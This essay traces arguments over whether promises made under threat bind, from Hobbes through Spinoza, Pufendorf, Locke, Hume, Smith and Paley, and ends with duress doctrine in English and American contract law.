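One can object that Hobbes's two kinds of fear are different. Chwang's diabetic promises money to a shopkeeper who did not cause his illness. People who set up a government together are perhaps like him, while a conquered people are like the mugger's victim. Hobbes can reply that the founders of a commonwealth also fear the people to whom they make their promises. But none of them has singled out another and demanded terms, and they all give up the same rights. A critic could therefore accept promises made out of general insecurity and reject those that a conqueror extorts. Hobbes's argument also assumes that the duty to obey must come from a promise.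 Someone who found another basis for that duty could call every promise made from fear void and still think that people should obey their governments.

### The Fool's reason to pay

Even if the captive owes the money, he may wonder why he should pay it once he is safe. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Fool, who admits that breaking a covenant is unjust but thinks it may still be reasonable when it benefits him. Hobbes limits his answer to cases in which one side has already performed or some power can compel the other side to perform, so it covers the captive, whose captor has already released him.

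Hobbes first argued that people should judge an action by what they could foresee, and that a lucky result does not make a reckless choice wise. He then argued that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenants declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Other people will accept him into their society only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their continuing to make that mistake.

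This is a good argument for keeping promises to allies, but a weaker one for keeping a promise to pay a mugger. If the victim tells nobody about her promise, her friends won't learn that she broke it. Even if they find out, they need not think that she would cheat them too, because most people see a difference between a friend and a mugger. A soldier who expects more wars has a better reason to pay his ransom, since his next captor may have heard whether he paid.

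Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes thought people have any reason besides self-interest to keep covenants. The philosopher Luciano Venezia argues in *Crucial Evidence* that he did. In his book *Hobbes on Legal Authority and Political Obligation* (2015), Venezia cites the ransomed prisoner and the robbery victim as evidence. Both still owe the money once they are free, even though they might be better off keeping it, which suggests the promise itself obliges them. Abellán Artacho (2017), in *Recensiones*, a review of the book, was not persuaded, because he thought the robbery case has a simpler solution if the sovereign steps in before the payment, either to forbid it or to guarantee it. That solution does not help with the ransom, since two enemies at war have no common sovereign. He also thought Hobbes appealed to both duty and interest.

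In *Liberty and contractual obligation*, Eggers reports Ludwig's view that Hobbes did not consistently separate the moral force of contracts from the prudential force of the laws of nature until *Leviathan*. If Ludwig is right, the promise of £100 in 1640 and the promise of ransom in 1651 may create different kinds of obligation, even though Hobbes held that both debtors must pay.

### Whether the captive's choice is his own

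Venezia thinks Hobbes believed in a real duty to keep coerced promises, but Venezia himself denies that there is one. He finds three separate arguments for the duty in Hobbes: that if such promises were void, no government could claim obedience; that prisoners would then die and wars would not end; and that a coerced promise is fully voluntary.

Hobbes's own view of human nature weakens the argument about prisoners. A captor will release a prisoner only if he expects to be paid, and Hobbes thought that words alone are too weak to make most people keep their promises. He held that where there is no government, only fear of God can strengthen a promise, because pride in keeping one's word is too rare to count on. The captor therefore has little reason to spare a prisoner merely because the prisoner would owe him the money. The argument explains why prisoners would want to be trustworthy, but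 it does not show that a released prisoner owes the ransom.

Venezia's main criticism is that a coerced promise does not express what the victim really wants, because someone else has deliberately limited her options and is using her as an instrument. In *Resenha*, another review of the book, Hirata (2016) answered that this simply rejects Hobbes's definition of the will as the last step in deliberation. Under that definition, it makes no difference how the person came to be choosing between those options. Abellán Artacho added that Venezia does not say how anyone could know what a person's "true" will is.

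Hirata's answer clears Hobbes of inconsistency, but it does not show that the victim owes anything. Venezia could accept that the promise is "voluntary" in Hobbes's sense and argue that a promise must meet a further condition to create an obligation, such as being free of another person's wrongful threat. Venezia would then not need to discover what the victim truly wanted, because the objection would be to what the mugger did.

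Luban defends Hobbes on broader grounds. He claims that Hobbes's account survives the most common objections and is politically better than the alternatives. In the interview with Collin, he suggested that the account disturbs modern readers because they attach so much moral importance to voluntary choice. Aristotle had thought voluntary choice necessary for praise and blame, but not the most important thing in judging an act. Luban also compared Hobbes with Robert Hale, an American legal scholar who saw coercion throughout economic life. On their view, nobody can eliminate coercion, and the practical question is how to distribute it for the common good.

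Employers and landlords often cut down the options of the people they bargain with, as Venezia complains the mugger does to his victim. If that were enough to cancel an agreement, many ordinary contracts would fail. Venezia can reply that a mugger threatens to violate his victim's rights and a landlord usually does not. That reply needs a moral standard for what rights people have, which Hobbes could supply only where a government defines them.

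The dispute then matters much less in practice for ordinary robbery. Someone who accepts Luban's view can still want the law to cancel promises made at gunpoint, and Hobbes allowed the sovereign to cancel them. But the weaker prince has no sovereign to release him. On Hobbes's account, he must keep the peace, however unjust the war that forced it on him, until his neighbour gives him a new reason to fear.

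## Spinoza, Pufendorf and Locke on what unjust force cannot create, 1670 to 1690

Within forty years of *Leviathan*, Baruch Spinoza, Samuel Pufendorf and John Locke had each argued, against Hobbes, that someone who promises a robber money under threat need not pay. Spinoza thought that a promise binds a person only as long as it is useful to him. Pufendorf and Locke took promises much more seriously, but held that nobody can acquire a right against a person by wronging her.

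### The robber and the twenty-day fast

In chapter 16 of the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), the Dutch philosopher Spinoza argued that each thing in nature has a right to do whatever it has the power to do. Big fish have every right to eat small ones, for example, and the same principle applies to people living without government. He also considered it a law of human nature that everyone chooses whichever of two goods he thinks greater and whichever of two evils he thinks smaller. He concluded that nobody will keep a promise except from hope of a greater good or fear of a greater evil, and that by natural right nobody has to.

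Spinoza gives two examples. In the first, a robber forces him to promise to hand over his goods whenever the robber likes. If he can get away by pretending to agree, he has the right to pretend. In the second, he sincerely promises someone to eat nothing for twenty days, then realises that he cannot do it without serious harm to himself. He may break this promise too, and act as though he had never made it, even if he is wrong about the harm, because people can act only on what they believe.

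Spinoza thought an agreement is valid only while it is useful, so he needed no special rule about fear. He discussed the robber's victim alongside a man who promised to fast, whom nobody had threatened, because he thought the same rule releases them both. By this rule, a victim who promised to mail a mugger money, and is now safe at home with the mugger gone for good, gains nothing by sending it and so owes nothing.

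The French philosopher Charles Ramond, in *L'irrévocabilité des promesses chez Hobbes* (2012), notes that the robbery victim in Spinoza's example uses the promise as a ruse, which partly offsets the advantage of the robber's weapon. He finds no such use of promises in Hobbes, who could not let terror weaken an agreement without weakening the one that founds the state. Spinoza relied less on a founding agreement and, Ramond notes, gave it up as a model in his later *Political Treatise*. For Spinoza, a ruler has authority as long as he can compel obedience, whether or not people gave him their power willingly. A conquered people must obey the conqueror only while he is strong, and allies need keep a treaty only while the danger or advantage that led to it lasts.

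This view also releases nearly everyone else. Chwang's diabetic, having drunk his orange juice, need not pay for it unless he expects to want credit again or fears a lawsuit. Spinoza accepted this difficulty. He wrote that nobody can safely rely on a promise unless something backs it, and that it is foolish to ask for lasting good faith without arranging for a breach to do the promisor more harm than good. His remedy was a state with the power to punish. In an endnote to the same chapter, he added that deceit cannot be evil where every man is his own judge, although some deceit is evil in society.

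This explains why courts make promises more reliable, but not why most people think that breaking a promise to a friend wrongs him while breaking one to a mugger does not, even when no court would hear either complaint.

### Why the robber cannot collect

Pufendorf, a German jurist, could not use Spinoza's argument because he considered keeping one's word a duty under natural law, without which people would lose most of the benefit of exchanging goods and services. He therefore had to find a defect particular to a promise made to a robber. He gave four sections of *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) to the thesis that fear invalidates promises, and stated the argument more briefly in *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature* (1673), his summary of the larger book.

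Pufendorf distinguished two kinds of fear: suspicion that the other party will cheat, and terror at a threat of serious harm. He agreed with Hobbes about the first. For the second, an agreement's validity depends on who made the threat and whether he had a right to make it. An agreement made from fear of a lawful authority is valid, but an agreement is invalid if one party unjustly forced the other into it.

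Pufendorf held that a robber who wrongfully frightens his victim into an agreement makes himself incapable of claiming anything under it. *Pufendorf and Universal Jurisprudence* defines a right as an "active moral power" to receive something from another person as a matter of necessity. A full promise gives the promisee this power, so the promisee must be capable of receiving it. Although Pufendorf discussed fear in a chapter on consent, this reasoning has little to do with the victim's state of mind.

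Pufendorf also argued from set-off, in which one debt cancels another. Anyone who causes a loss must make it good, since a ban on injuring people would be pointless if offenders could keep the proceeds. Suppose the mugger comes to collect the $100 his victim promised him. If she paid, his threat would have caused her a loss of $100, and he would have to return the money at once. The two debts are equal, so they cancel and she need not pay. Grotius had started from the same duty to repair damage, but held that she remained bound until the mugger released her.

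If the mugger is incapable of acquiring a right, he has no claim at all, whereas under set-off he has a claim that the victim can cancel with her own claim against him. The difference matters if he sells his claim to a debt collector who knows nothing about the gun. The collector could argue that he injured nobody and owes her nothing, and she would need a further rule to use her claim against the mugger as a defence against the collector. Incapacity therefore protects her better, though Pufendorf did less to prove it. Set-off requires only that wrongdoers repair the damage they do, which is much harder to deny.

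Hobbes could still say that the victim received her life in exchange for her promise. Pufendorf's remarks on gratitude suggest the reply that a man who pulls someone out of the water has earned nothing if he threw that person in.

Pufendorf treated fear of a third party differently. Under his rule, a traveller who fears bandits and promises money to an armed guide must pay, because the guide did nothing to disqualify himself and deserves a reward for removing the danger. The Roman jurist Pomponius had said much the same about a man who takes a fee for defending someone from robbers.

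The case is harder if a bandit forces the traveller to promise money to the bandit's sister, who knows nothing about it. She has wronged nobody, so she can hold a right, but she has not removed any danger either and has no claim to a reward. Pufendorf's rule for fraud suggests an answer. When an outsider tricks someone into a contract with an innocent person, the contract stands and the victim recovers her loss from the trickster. By the same rule, the traveller would have to pay the sister and recover the money from the bandit, which seems hard on him. The Roman remedy for fear went the other way and let victims recover property even from holders who had threatened nobody. Modern courts also have to decide which innocent party should bear the loss.

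### The dagger and the deeds

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke argued against the view that conquest gives a right to rule. He imagined a robber who breaks into his house and, with a dagger at his throat, makes him seal deeds conveying his estate. The robber gains no title to the estate, and Locke thought that an unjust conqueror likewise gains no title to a country. The conqueror's crown and many followers don't change this, though they may make the crime worse. Locke remarked that great robbers punish little ones but receive "laurels and triumphs" themselves because they are too strong for justice to reach.

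Locke treated a conquered people's promise of future obedience separately from deeds, which transfer property immediately. He argued that a conqueror who claims the defeated consented to his rule admits that he needs their consent. He then asked whether a promise extorted by force, without right, counts as consent, and answered that such promises "bind not at all". Whatever one man takes from another by force still belongs to the victim, and the taker must return it immediately. The owner of a horse taken by force may also take it back. In the same way, a man who extorts a promise must release the promiser, who may otherwise release himself and choose whether to perform. The law of nature obliges people only through its own rules, so a violation of those rules cannot oblige the victim.

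Locke's comparison with a stolen horse is awkward because a horse thief has something to return, while a robber who extorts a promise has nothing to give back if the promise never bound anyone. Locke's talk of release sounds more like Grotius, except that Locke lets the victim act alone. His last step is also too broad, since breaking the rules often creates obligations, such as the thief's duty to return the horse. Locke needs only the claim that nobody gains a right against a person by wronging him, which is close to Pufendorf's view.

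Locke's best reply to Hobbes is his example of a man who, with a pistol at his breast, reaches into his own pocket and gives a thief his purse. The man acts voluntarily by Hobbes's definition of the will, but hardly anyone believes the thief now owns the purse. If handing over money at gunpoint does not transfer ownership of it, it is hard to see why a promise at gunpoint should transfer a right to money. Hobbes could answer that everyone has a right to everything in the condition of mere nature, so the thief has as good a claim to the purse as the man carrying it. Locke thought that people have property and rights before they have governments, and much of his disagreement with Hobbes over extorted promises stems from this view.

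He did not reject these promises because he thought little of promises in general. He wrote that grants, promises and oaths tie even God.

### What a just conqueror may take

Locke allowed a just conqueror more than an unjust one, though much less than conquerors usually took. A just conqueror gains absolute power over the lives of those who joined the unjust war against him, because they forfeited their lives by using unjust force. He gains no power over people who stayed out of the war, or over his own followers. Locke used this last point against those who based the English monarchy on the Norman conquest. He argued that even if William had a right to make war, he could have gained dominion only over the Saxons and Britons, and it would be very hard to prove that a particular Englishman was not descended from the Normans.

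Locke also denied the conqueror any right to the property of the defeated, beyond compensation for his losses and the cost of the war. A man may kill a thief who attacks him on the highway, but he may not take the thief's money and let him go, because that would be robbery. Compensation must leave a defeated man's wife her own share and his children enough to live on. It will seldom amount to a whole country, he argued, because war usually destroys a year or two of produce, seldom four or five, and even five years' produce is not worth the permanent loss of land where all the land is occupied. The children of the defeated are free, so the conqueror's absolute power does not extend beyond the people who fought him.

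Locke did not say explicitly whether a guilty army's promises bind. He rejected promises extorted "without right", so a defeated aggressor might still owe the compensation he promises. Two prisoners could then make the same promise under the same threat, and only the one whose side had fought an unjust war would owe the money. Hobbes thought that the justice of the conqueror's cause made no difference.

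### Fear without a wrong

For Pufendorf and Locke, an extorted promise is void because the threatener has wronged the promiser, not because the promiser was afraid. This gives sensible results in emergencies. The diabetic and the traveller may be as terrified as the mugger's victim, but the shopkeeper and the guide have not wronged them, so their promises to pay are binding. Hobbes's founders of a commonwealth are also bound, so long as none of them has extorted the agreement.

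Ramond defends Hobbes, much as Luban does, by pointing to the pressure in ordinary dealings, as when someone short of cash sells his car quickly for less than he might have got. This doesn't count against Pufendorf's or Locke's view, because the buyer has done nothing wrong. But they do have to say which kinds of pressure are wrongs, and that is not always obvious, as with the shopkeeper who overcharges the diabetic.

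Someone also has to decide whose force was unjust, and in a settled country a court can do so. Locke admitted that a conquered people has no court on earth, but said that they may "appeal to heaven", meaning that they may go to war, as the biblical leader Jephthah did, and keep trying until they recover a government that the majority accepts. He answered the objection that this would cause endless trouble by saying that it would cause no more than justice does when it is open to everyone. He added that a man who appeals to heaven must be sure that he is right, because he will answer to a judge whom nobody can deceive.

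The comparison is unconvincing. A court can end a dispute and punish a groundless claim, while divine judgment comes too late to stop a war. Both sides usually think they are in the right, so the defeated will nearly always consider their promises void. A victor who expects this has less reason to trust them and more reason to keep them in chains, as Hobbes had feared. But Hobbes's own rule is not much more stable, since he let the weaker prince judge for himself whether a new cause of fear had arisen. Locke can also reply that the lack of a judge makes it hard to settle whether a conqueror has a right, but does not give him one. He wrote that conquerors seldom trouble to separate the innocent from the guilty, but that "this alters not the right".

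### What the victim may still owe

In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, Pufendorf denied that anyone can have an obligation to himself. On this view, if a mugger has no right to the money his victim promised him, she does not owe it to herself to pay him either. A good reason to agree is that a promisee can release the promiser, so anyone who owed something to himself could cancel the obligation whenever he liked. The victim may want to pay because she takes pride in keeping her word, but that does not oblige her to.

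Pufendorf agreed with Hobbes in rejecting the view that a victim who swore an oath owes performance to God. He argued that an oath only strengthens an existing obligation, so it cannot repair a defective promise, and that someone who extorts an oath by fear has no good title to performance. Locke used the biblical example of Hezekiah, king of Judah, who he thought had very probably agreed to do homage and pay tribute to the Assyrians. Because God helped Hezekiah when he rebelled, Locke concluded that shaking off a power imposed by force is no offence before God, even when promises have been made to it.

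Pufendorf defined a lie narrowly, as saying something other than what one thinks to a person who has a right to the truth. He allowed people to invent stories to thwart someone's evil intentions. A mugger's victim who promises to pay without meaning to does little more than that, so on Pufendorf's account her insincerity does not seem wrong.

She might also have a duty to pay if paying would do more to save future captives than to encourage robbers, but she would owe that duty to the captives, not to the mugger.

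Neither Pufendorf's incapacity argument nor his set-off argument rules out an obligation that nobody has a right to enforce. Pufendorf himself recognised "imperfect" promises, which oblige the promiser without giving anyone a right to demand performance. Grotius had also held that a promise can bind in this way. For example, an influential man might seriously promise to recommend someone for a post while wanting it understood that the other cannot insist. The mugger's victim is not much like this man, since he chose to commit himself on those terms and she was trying to avoid being shot. A captive who thought of the ransom himself and sincerely offered it is a little closer to the influential man.

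## Hume, Smith and Paley on what promising is for, 1739 to 1790

Pufendorf and Locke held that a robber's victim owes him nothing because he wronged her. The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed that she owes nothing but did not think natural rights explained why. He argued that people invented promising because it is useful, and that a promise binds only where the public interest requires it. Adam Smith asked whether breaking a promise to a highwayman might still be dishonourable. William Paley, an English clergyman, asked whether mankind would gain or lose if highwaymen could trust such promises.

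### Why people invented promising

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739-40), Hume first argued that nothing in the promiser's mind could create an obligation. A desire to do the thing cannot be the source, because people promise things they openly dislike doing. A resolution to do it is not enough, because a resolution alone obliges nobody. Nor can the promiser be willing the action itself, because the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. The only remaining possibility is that the promiser wills the obligation, which Hume thought absurd. In his moral theory, people are obliged to do something when leaving it undone arouses a certain kind of displeasure, and nobody can produce that feeling just by deciding to.

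Hume also argued that people have no natural motive to keep promises. A father looks after his children out of affection as well as duty, but someone who thought promises created no duty would have no inclination to keep them.

Hume's own explanation starts with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but they do not care about each other, and whoever helps first cannot be sure the other will return the favour. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests. People solve this problem by agreeing on a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" and then breaks their word loses other people's trust, so a farmer who has already been helped has a selfish reason to help in return.

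Moral feeling comes later, encouraged by education, politicians and a sense of the public interest. It is needed because most people in a large society will never find out that someone broke his word, as Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023) explains.

In *Hume on Promising and Self-Obligation* (2025), Rachel Cohon argues that Hume thought people could oblige themselves intentionally, though not by a mental act alone. On her reading, the convention of promising gives a speaker the power to change how the community feels about an action, and that change makes the action obligatory. If Cohon is right, a community could withhold this power in some situations. If nobody blamed people for breaking their word to muggers, a victim who said "I promise" at gunpoint would change nobody's feelings and so would not oblige herself.

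### The surgeon and the robber

Near the end of the section, Hume compared two frightened men. One is dangerously wounded and promises a surgeon a suitable fee to cure him. The other promises money to a robber. Hume thought the wounded man must certainly pay, and he took it as generally accepted that force releases the other man from his promise.

Yet the two men are in much the same state of mind. Each fears death, understands what he is saying and would rather part with the money than die. Hume wrote that "force is not essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear". If the obligation came from the promiser's will, either both promises or neither should bind. Since only one does, he concluded that our different feelings about them must rest entirely on "public interest and convenience".

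Hobbes had also thought that fear is a motive like any other, and had concluded that the robber's victim must keep his promise to pay. Hume accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. He assumed without argument, as most people do, that forced promises are invalid, and used this as evidence about where the obligation to keep promises comes from.

Hume found similar evidence in other rules about promising. A man who says "I promise" as an obvious joke is not bound, but one who secretly intends to cheat is, even if his listener suspects it. Hume contrasted this with the doctrine that a priest who secretly withdraws his intention destroys the sacrament he is performing. A similar doctrine about promises would let anyone escape a debt by claiming not to have meant it, so people did not adopt one. Hume thought such irregular rules made sense if people had designed them for their own convenience,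 but not if the obligation came naturally from an act of the mind. Under these rules, the mugger's victim cannot excuse herself by saying she never intended to pay, and has to rely on the exception for force.

Hume did not say which public interests distinguish the surgeon from the robber. In notes for a class on consent, a lecturer at Pomona College gives the obvious answer, that a rule requiring patients to pay makes doctors willing to treat them, while a rule requiring victims to pay would encourage muggings. The same reasoning may explain why Hume specified a suitable fee. The public needs surgeons to earn enough that they will come when called, and that does not require letting them take a dying man's whole estate.

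### Whether natural rights explain the cases as well

Locke and Pufendorf could accept everything Hume said about the two promisers' motives. They distinguish the cases because the robber caused the danger and the surgeon did not. Hume overlooked this difference because he compared only the promisers. His example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the promiser's will is enough to create an obligation, but not for someone who adds that nobody can gain a right by wronging the promiser.

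Hume could reply that rights are themselves conventions. He thought that people invented the rules of property for the same kind of reason they invented promising, so an appeal to the victim's right to her purse would lead back to the public interest. This reply works less well for the threat to her life. Hume counted humanity among the natural virtues, which do not depend on convention, so on his theory people could condemn the robber's threat to kill without first agreeing on any rules. He would still need to explain why that condemnation plays no part in releasing the victim from her promise.

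Hume's theory does better than Pufendorf's when a bandit forces a traveller to promise money to the bandit's innocent sister. Pufendorf could not easily deny her claim, but Hume can say that if such promises were binding, bandits would make their victims promise money to the bandits' relatives.

His theory also gives a reason to keep a peace made under threat, whichever side was in the wrong, if wars would otherwise last longer. Locke, by contrast, would have to say that an unjust victor gained no right from the promise.

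But suppose that robbers in some country nearly always kill victims who cannot pay, and that many fewer people would die if robbers trusted victims' promises to pay later. Hume's theory then seems to imply that victims there must pay. It is hard to believe that a robber could acquire a claim to someone's money because other robbers were so murderous. Locke's view avoids this result, since the robber has wronged his victim whatever the effect on other people.

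### The passenger who woke at sea

Hobbes had warned that if fear invalidated promises, nobody would have a duty to obey a government founded on conquest. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), avoided this problem by denying that the duty to obey comes from a promise. He thought almost every government on record had begun in conquest or usurpation. He argued that people should obey because society could not survive without magistrates, just as they should keep promises because commerce would fail if nobody did. Basing the duty to obey on the duty to keep promises adds nothing, since both rest on the needs of society. So Hume could deny that promises made to robbers are binding without weakening the duty to obey the state.

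Locke had argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to the authority of a ship's master by staying on board, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

This seems to conflict with what Hume had written about the surgeon. He thought the passenger could not be said to consent, because his only alternative was to drown, but he thought the wounded man must pay even though his only alternative was to die. The Pomona lecturer concludes that Hume was not entirely consistent. Hume may never have compared the two passages, since they are eight years apart and, according to Radcliffe (2025) in *Introduction*, he left the Treatise's detailed discussion of promises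 out of his later works.

There is a good defence of Hume, though, if we read him as saying that the lack of an alternative prevents people from inferring a promise but does not cancel one that someone has actually made. The patient said that he would pay, whereas the passenger said nothing and only stayed on board. Because he would have died if he had left, his staying shows nothing about his wishes. The same concern appears in Hume's example of a usurper who keeps a country quiet for ten or twelve years with well-disciplined troops. The people hate him, and they rejoice when their old prince returns. They lived under both rulers, so living there cannot show that they consented to one and not the other.

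The defence has limits. Hume wrote that the peasant lacks a "free choice", which sounds like an objection to the consent itself as well as to the evidence for it. He also did not say whether the passenger would be bound if he woke and the master made him swear obedience by threatening to throw him into the sea. By the reasoning of the Treatise, that should depend on whether the public gains from holding people to such oaths. The passenger might have good reason to follow the master's orders in a storm regardless of the oath.

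Hume's account is much more favorable to conquerors than Locke's. Hume argued that almost every title to land or power goes back to fraud or violence, and that society could not function if people examined every title closely. He thought that people may at first obey a conqueror only from fear, but that long possession gradually makes them regard his family as their lawful rulers. Their later allegiance does not depend on anything they said at the start.

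### Smith and the dishonour of breaking faith

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) considers a traveller who promises money to a highwayman under threat of death. Smith thought that writers on such cases had often confused jurisprudence with casuistry, the study of cases of conscience. Jurisprudence deals with what a person may use force to obtain, or what a judge should make someone do, while casuistry deals with what a good man should think himself bound to do.

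Smith had no doubt that, as a matter of jurisprudence, it would be ridiculous for a court to enforce a promise that a highwayman had extorted from a traveller. The highwayman committed a crime when he extorted the promise and would commit another if he extorted the money. He cannot complain that the traveller deceived him, because the traveller could justly have killed him.

Smith found the question of conscience harder. He agreed that breaking the promise does the robber no injury, but wondered whether the traveller owes something to his own "dignity and honour". Among earlier writers, Cicero, Pufendorf and Smith's teacher Francis Hutcheson thought that such a promise deserves no regard, while some of the church fathers and several later casuists thought that it binds.

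Smith appealed to what people commonly feel. He thought a gentleman who promised a highwayman five pounds and did not pay would incur some blame, but that it would be very wrong to ruin one's family to keep such a promise, and absurd to pay a thief £100,000 even if one could afford it. He thought the right course also depends on the gentleman's circumstances, how solemnly he promised and how the robber treated him, since more seems due to a highwayman who behaves gallantly. Smith suggested generally keeping the promise unless it conflicts with a more important duty, such as one to the public or to one's family, but he denied that any rule could fix the largest sum the gentleman might owe.

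The point about gallantry is doubtful. A polite highwayman is better than a brutal one, but the traveller would have been better off meeting neither, and it is odd that good manners should give the robber a claim to money.

Smith thought that even a traveller who is right not to pay incurs some dishonour and would not enjoy telling the story. He explained that treachery is dangerous and often easy to get away with, so people come to associate shame with every broken promise, whatever the excuse. This disposition is useful in general, but it affects people even where it does no good. Cohon (2006), in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind*, points out that a trustworthy person keeps a promise because it is a promise, even when the other party will gain nothing from it or will come to harm. Someone with that habit might well feel uneasy about cheating a robber.

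Smith's explanation does not show that the traveller has done anything wrong. He compared the dishonour of breaking faith to that of losing one's chastity, and wrote that "even a rape dishonours", although the victim's mind is innocent. People who think a rape victim should be ashamed are mistaken, and people who think the traveller should be ashamed of breaking his promise could be making the same kind of mistake. Smith made a better argument when he remarked that nobody would want as a friend a man who made such promises easily and broke them without a second thought. But that man's fault may be a general indifference to the truth, which a traveller who lies once, with a pistol at his head, need not share.

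Smith also wrote that a brave man should die rather than make a promise that he can "neither keep without folly, nor violate without ignominy". This is hard to reconcile with his view that duties to one's family can outweigh such a promise. If a father may break one to avoid ruining his children, he presumably may also make one to avoid leaving them fatherless.

Smith's position is still an alternative to both Hobbes's and Locke's, because it separates whether the robber has a claim to what he was promised from whether the victim has reason to keep the promise. Pufendorf's objection to obligations owed to oneself does little to weaken this position, because a man who is ashamed of having lied cannot remove the dishonour by forgiving himself.

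### Paley's purse of money

In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), William Paley described a highwayman who finds too little to steal and prepares to murder his victim. The victim swears to leave a purse of money at an agreed place if the highwayman spares him. The highwayman believes him and lets him go.

Paley thought promises bind because people need to be able to rely on them. So whether a promise made to a robber binds depends on whether mankind benefits, on the whole, from trust in such promises. This trust can save victims' lives, but it also makes robbery easier and allows almost unlimited extortion. A robber who takes only cash can get no more than his victim is carrying, but one who could rely on promises might demand everything the victim owns.

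Paley did not decide which consequence matters more, and he wrote that the doubt about such promises comes from the difficulty of weighing the two. He then turned to cases he found plainer. A troublemaker promises to behave so that a magistrate will let him out of jail, and a prisoner of war promises to return by a certain date if his captors release him. Paley held that both must keep their word because trust in their promises is as useful as trust in anyone else's. Other moralists said instead that these promises were binding because the pressure on the men was just.

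A prisoner should therefore go back even if his captors are fighting an unjust war. Regulus would have been right to return to Carthage whoever was to blame for the war.

To settle the robbery case, Paley would have needed to know how many robbers would otherwise kill, how many would accept a promise instead, and how many more robberies there would be if victims reliably paid, and he had no such figures. Economists and game theorists have since built formal models of the same trade-off.

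Once a victim is safe, paying cannot save her life, and if robbers do not generally trust such promises, one secret payment will hardly change their minds. Paley would answer that people should judge an action by what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same. This rule stops her from treating her case as an exception, but it does not answer the question he left unsettled.

Paley's hesitation is awkward for Hume, whose explanation of the surgeon and the robber works only if paying robbers is against the public interest. Paley also based promises on their usefulness, and he could not tell whether paying robbers was against the public interest. Yet hardly anyone doubts that the robber has no claim to the money, and Smith did not estimate how many lives enforcing the promise might save before calling it absurd for a court to do so. Hume could reply that education makes people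 certain of rules whose usefulness they have never calculated. But it is simpler to suppose that people are also responding to what the robber did to his victim.

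## Duress in contract law, from threats to life to economic pressure

Paley could not decide whether mankind would gain from trusting promises made to highwaymen. English judges did not have to settle that question, because they had long let people cancel contracts they had signed in fear for their lives. The judges found it harder to decide which lesser threats should also allow someone to cancel a contract.

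### Life, limb and liberty

William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that a man could escape a bond or deed if he had sealed it for fear of losing his life or a limb, or because someone was unlawfully holding him prisoner. Fear of a beating was not enough, nor was fear that someone would burn his house or take his goods. Blackstone reasoned that a court can award money for a beating or a burnt house, but that nothing makes up for the loss of a life or limb. He also required a fear that would move a firm man, a test that came from the Roman law of *metus*.

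A lawsuit to recover withheld property is little help to someone who needs it immediately. In *Astley v Reynolds* (1731), a man had pawned his silver plate for £20, and the pawnbroker would not return it unless he paid £10 in interest, which was more than the law allowed. He paid, sued for the excess and won. But in *Skeate v Beale* (1841), a tenant whose landlord had seized his goods for unpaid rent got them back by agreeing to pay what the landlord claimed. The court held him to the agreement, although he later said that he had owed far less.

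A threat to goods could therefore undo a payment but not a promise to pay. A tenant who handed over the money could sue to recover it, while one who promised to pay next month still had to pay. This is hard to justify, since the second tenant has not yet lost anything. Beatson (1974), in *Duress as a Vitiating Factor in Contract*, noted that the textbooks based the rule almost entirely on *Skeate v Beale*, and that within three years of that decision a judge had suggested the court had stated the rule too broadly.

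In the later 1970s, English judges began to accept that a threat to someone's business could also be duress. In the usual case, one party to a contract threatens to break it unless the other pays more.

### A deliberate choice

Judges often explained duress by saying that the threat had "overborne" the victim's will. That describes someone whose hand is physically forced to sign, but not most victims.

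In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian case appealed to the Privy Council, a managing director named Barton had signed deeds buying out Armstrong, the company's former chairman, who had threatened to have him murdered. The trial judge found that the threats frightened Barton, but that he signed mainly because he thought the deal was commercially necessary. The Privy Council released him from the deeds by three to two. The majority held that it was enough for the threats to be one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them, and that Armstrong had to prove they had made no difference. If the test had been whether Barton had lost the power to choose, the judges would probably have enforced the deeds, because he had weighed the deal on commercial grounds.

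The House of Lords considered economic pressure in the *Universe Sentinel* case, reported in 1983. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which campaigned against shipowners who registered their vessels in countries with weak labour laws, organised a boycott that kept the *Universe Sentinel*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, in a Welsh port. The owners gave in to the federation's demands, which included $6,480 for its welfare fund, and then sued to recover that sum. The federation conceded that it had used economic duress but argued that the law protecting trade disputes made the pressure legitimate. The Lords ruled three to two that it had to repay the money.

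Lord Diplock explained that victims like these owners understand perfectly well what they are agreeing to, but can revoke their consent because the other party obtained it by pressure the law does not regard as legitimate. Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, writes that this reasoning displaced the theory of the overborne will, which had conflicted with earlier cases and obscured the victim's conscious choice to give in. The newer reasoning also explains why the contract is voidable rather than void. The victim did agree, just as the jurist Paul's frightened heir did accept his inheritance, but may withdraw that agreement.

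Courts have therefore accepted Hobbes's claim that a frightened person chooses, while rejecting his conclusion that he must perform.

The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) sets out the current English tests. The pressure must have been illegitimate and must have caused the victim to make the contract. In economic cases, it must have been a significant cause, and the victim must also have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. A company that could easily have found another supplier will usually fail this last test. Someone who receives a death threat has less to prove, because under *Barton* the threat need only have been one reason among several.

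### Void, voidable and the innocent promisee

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 174, physical compulsion, such as moving someone's hand across the paper, produces no contract. Under section 175, a party may cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat left them no reasonable alternative to agreeing. Improper threats, listed in section 176, include threats to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted, to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, and to break the duty of good faith under an existing contract. If the resulting exchange is unfair, some other threats also count, such as a threat to do something that would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.

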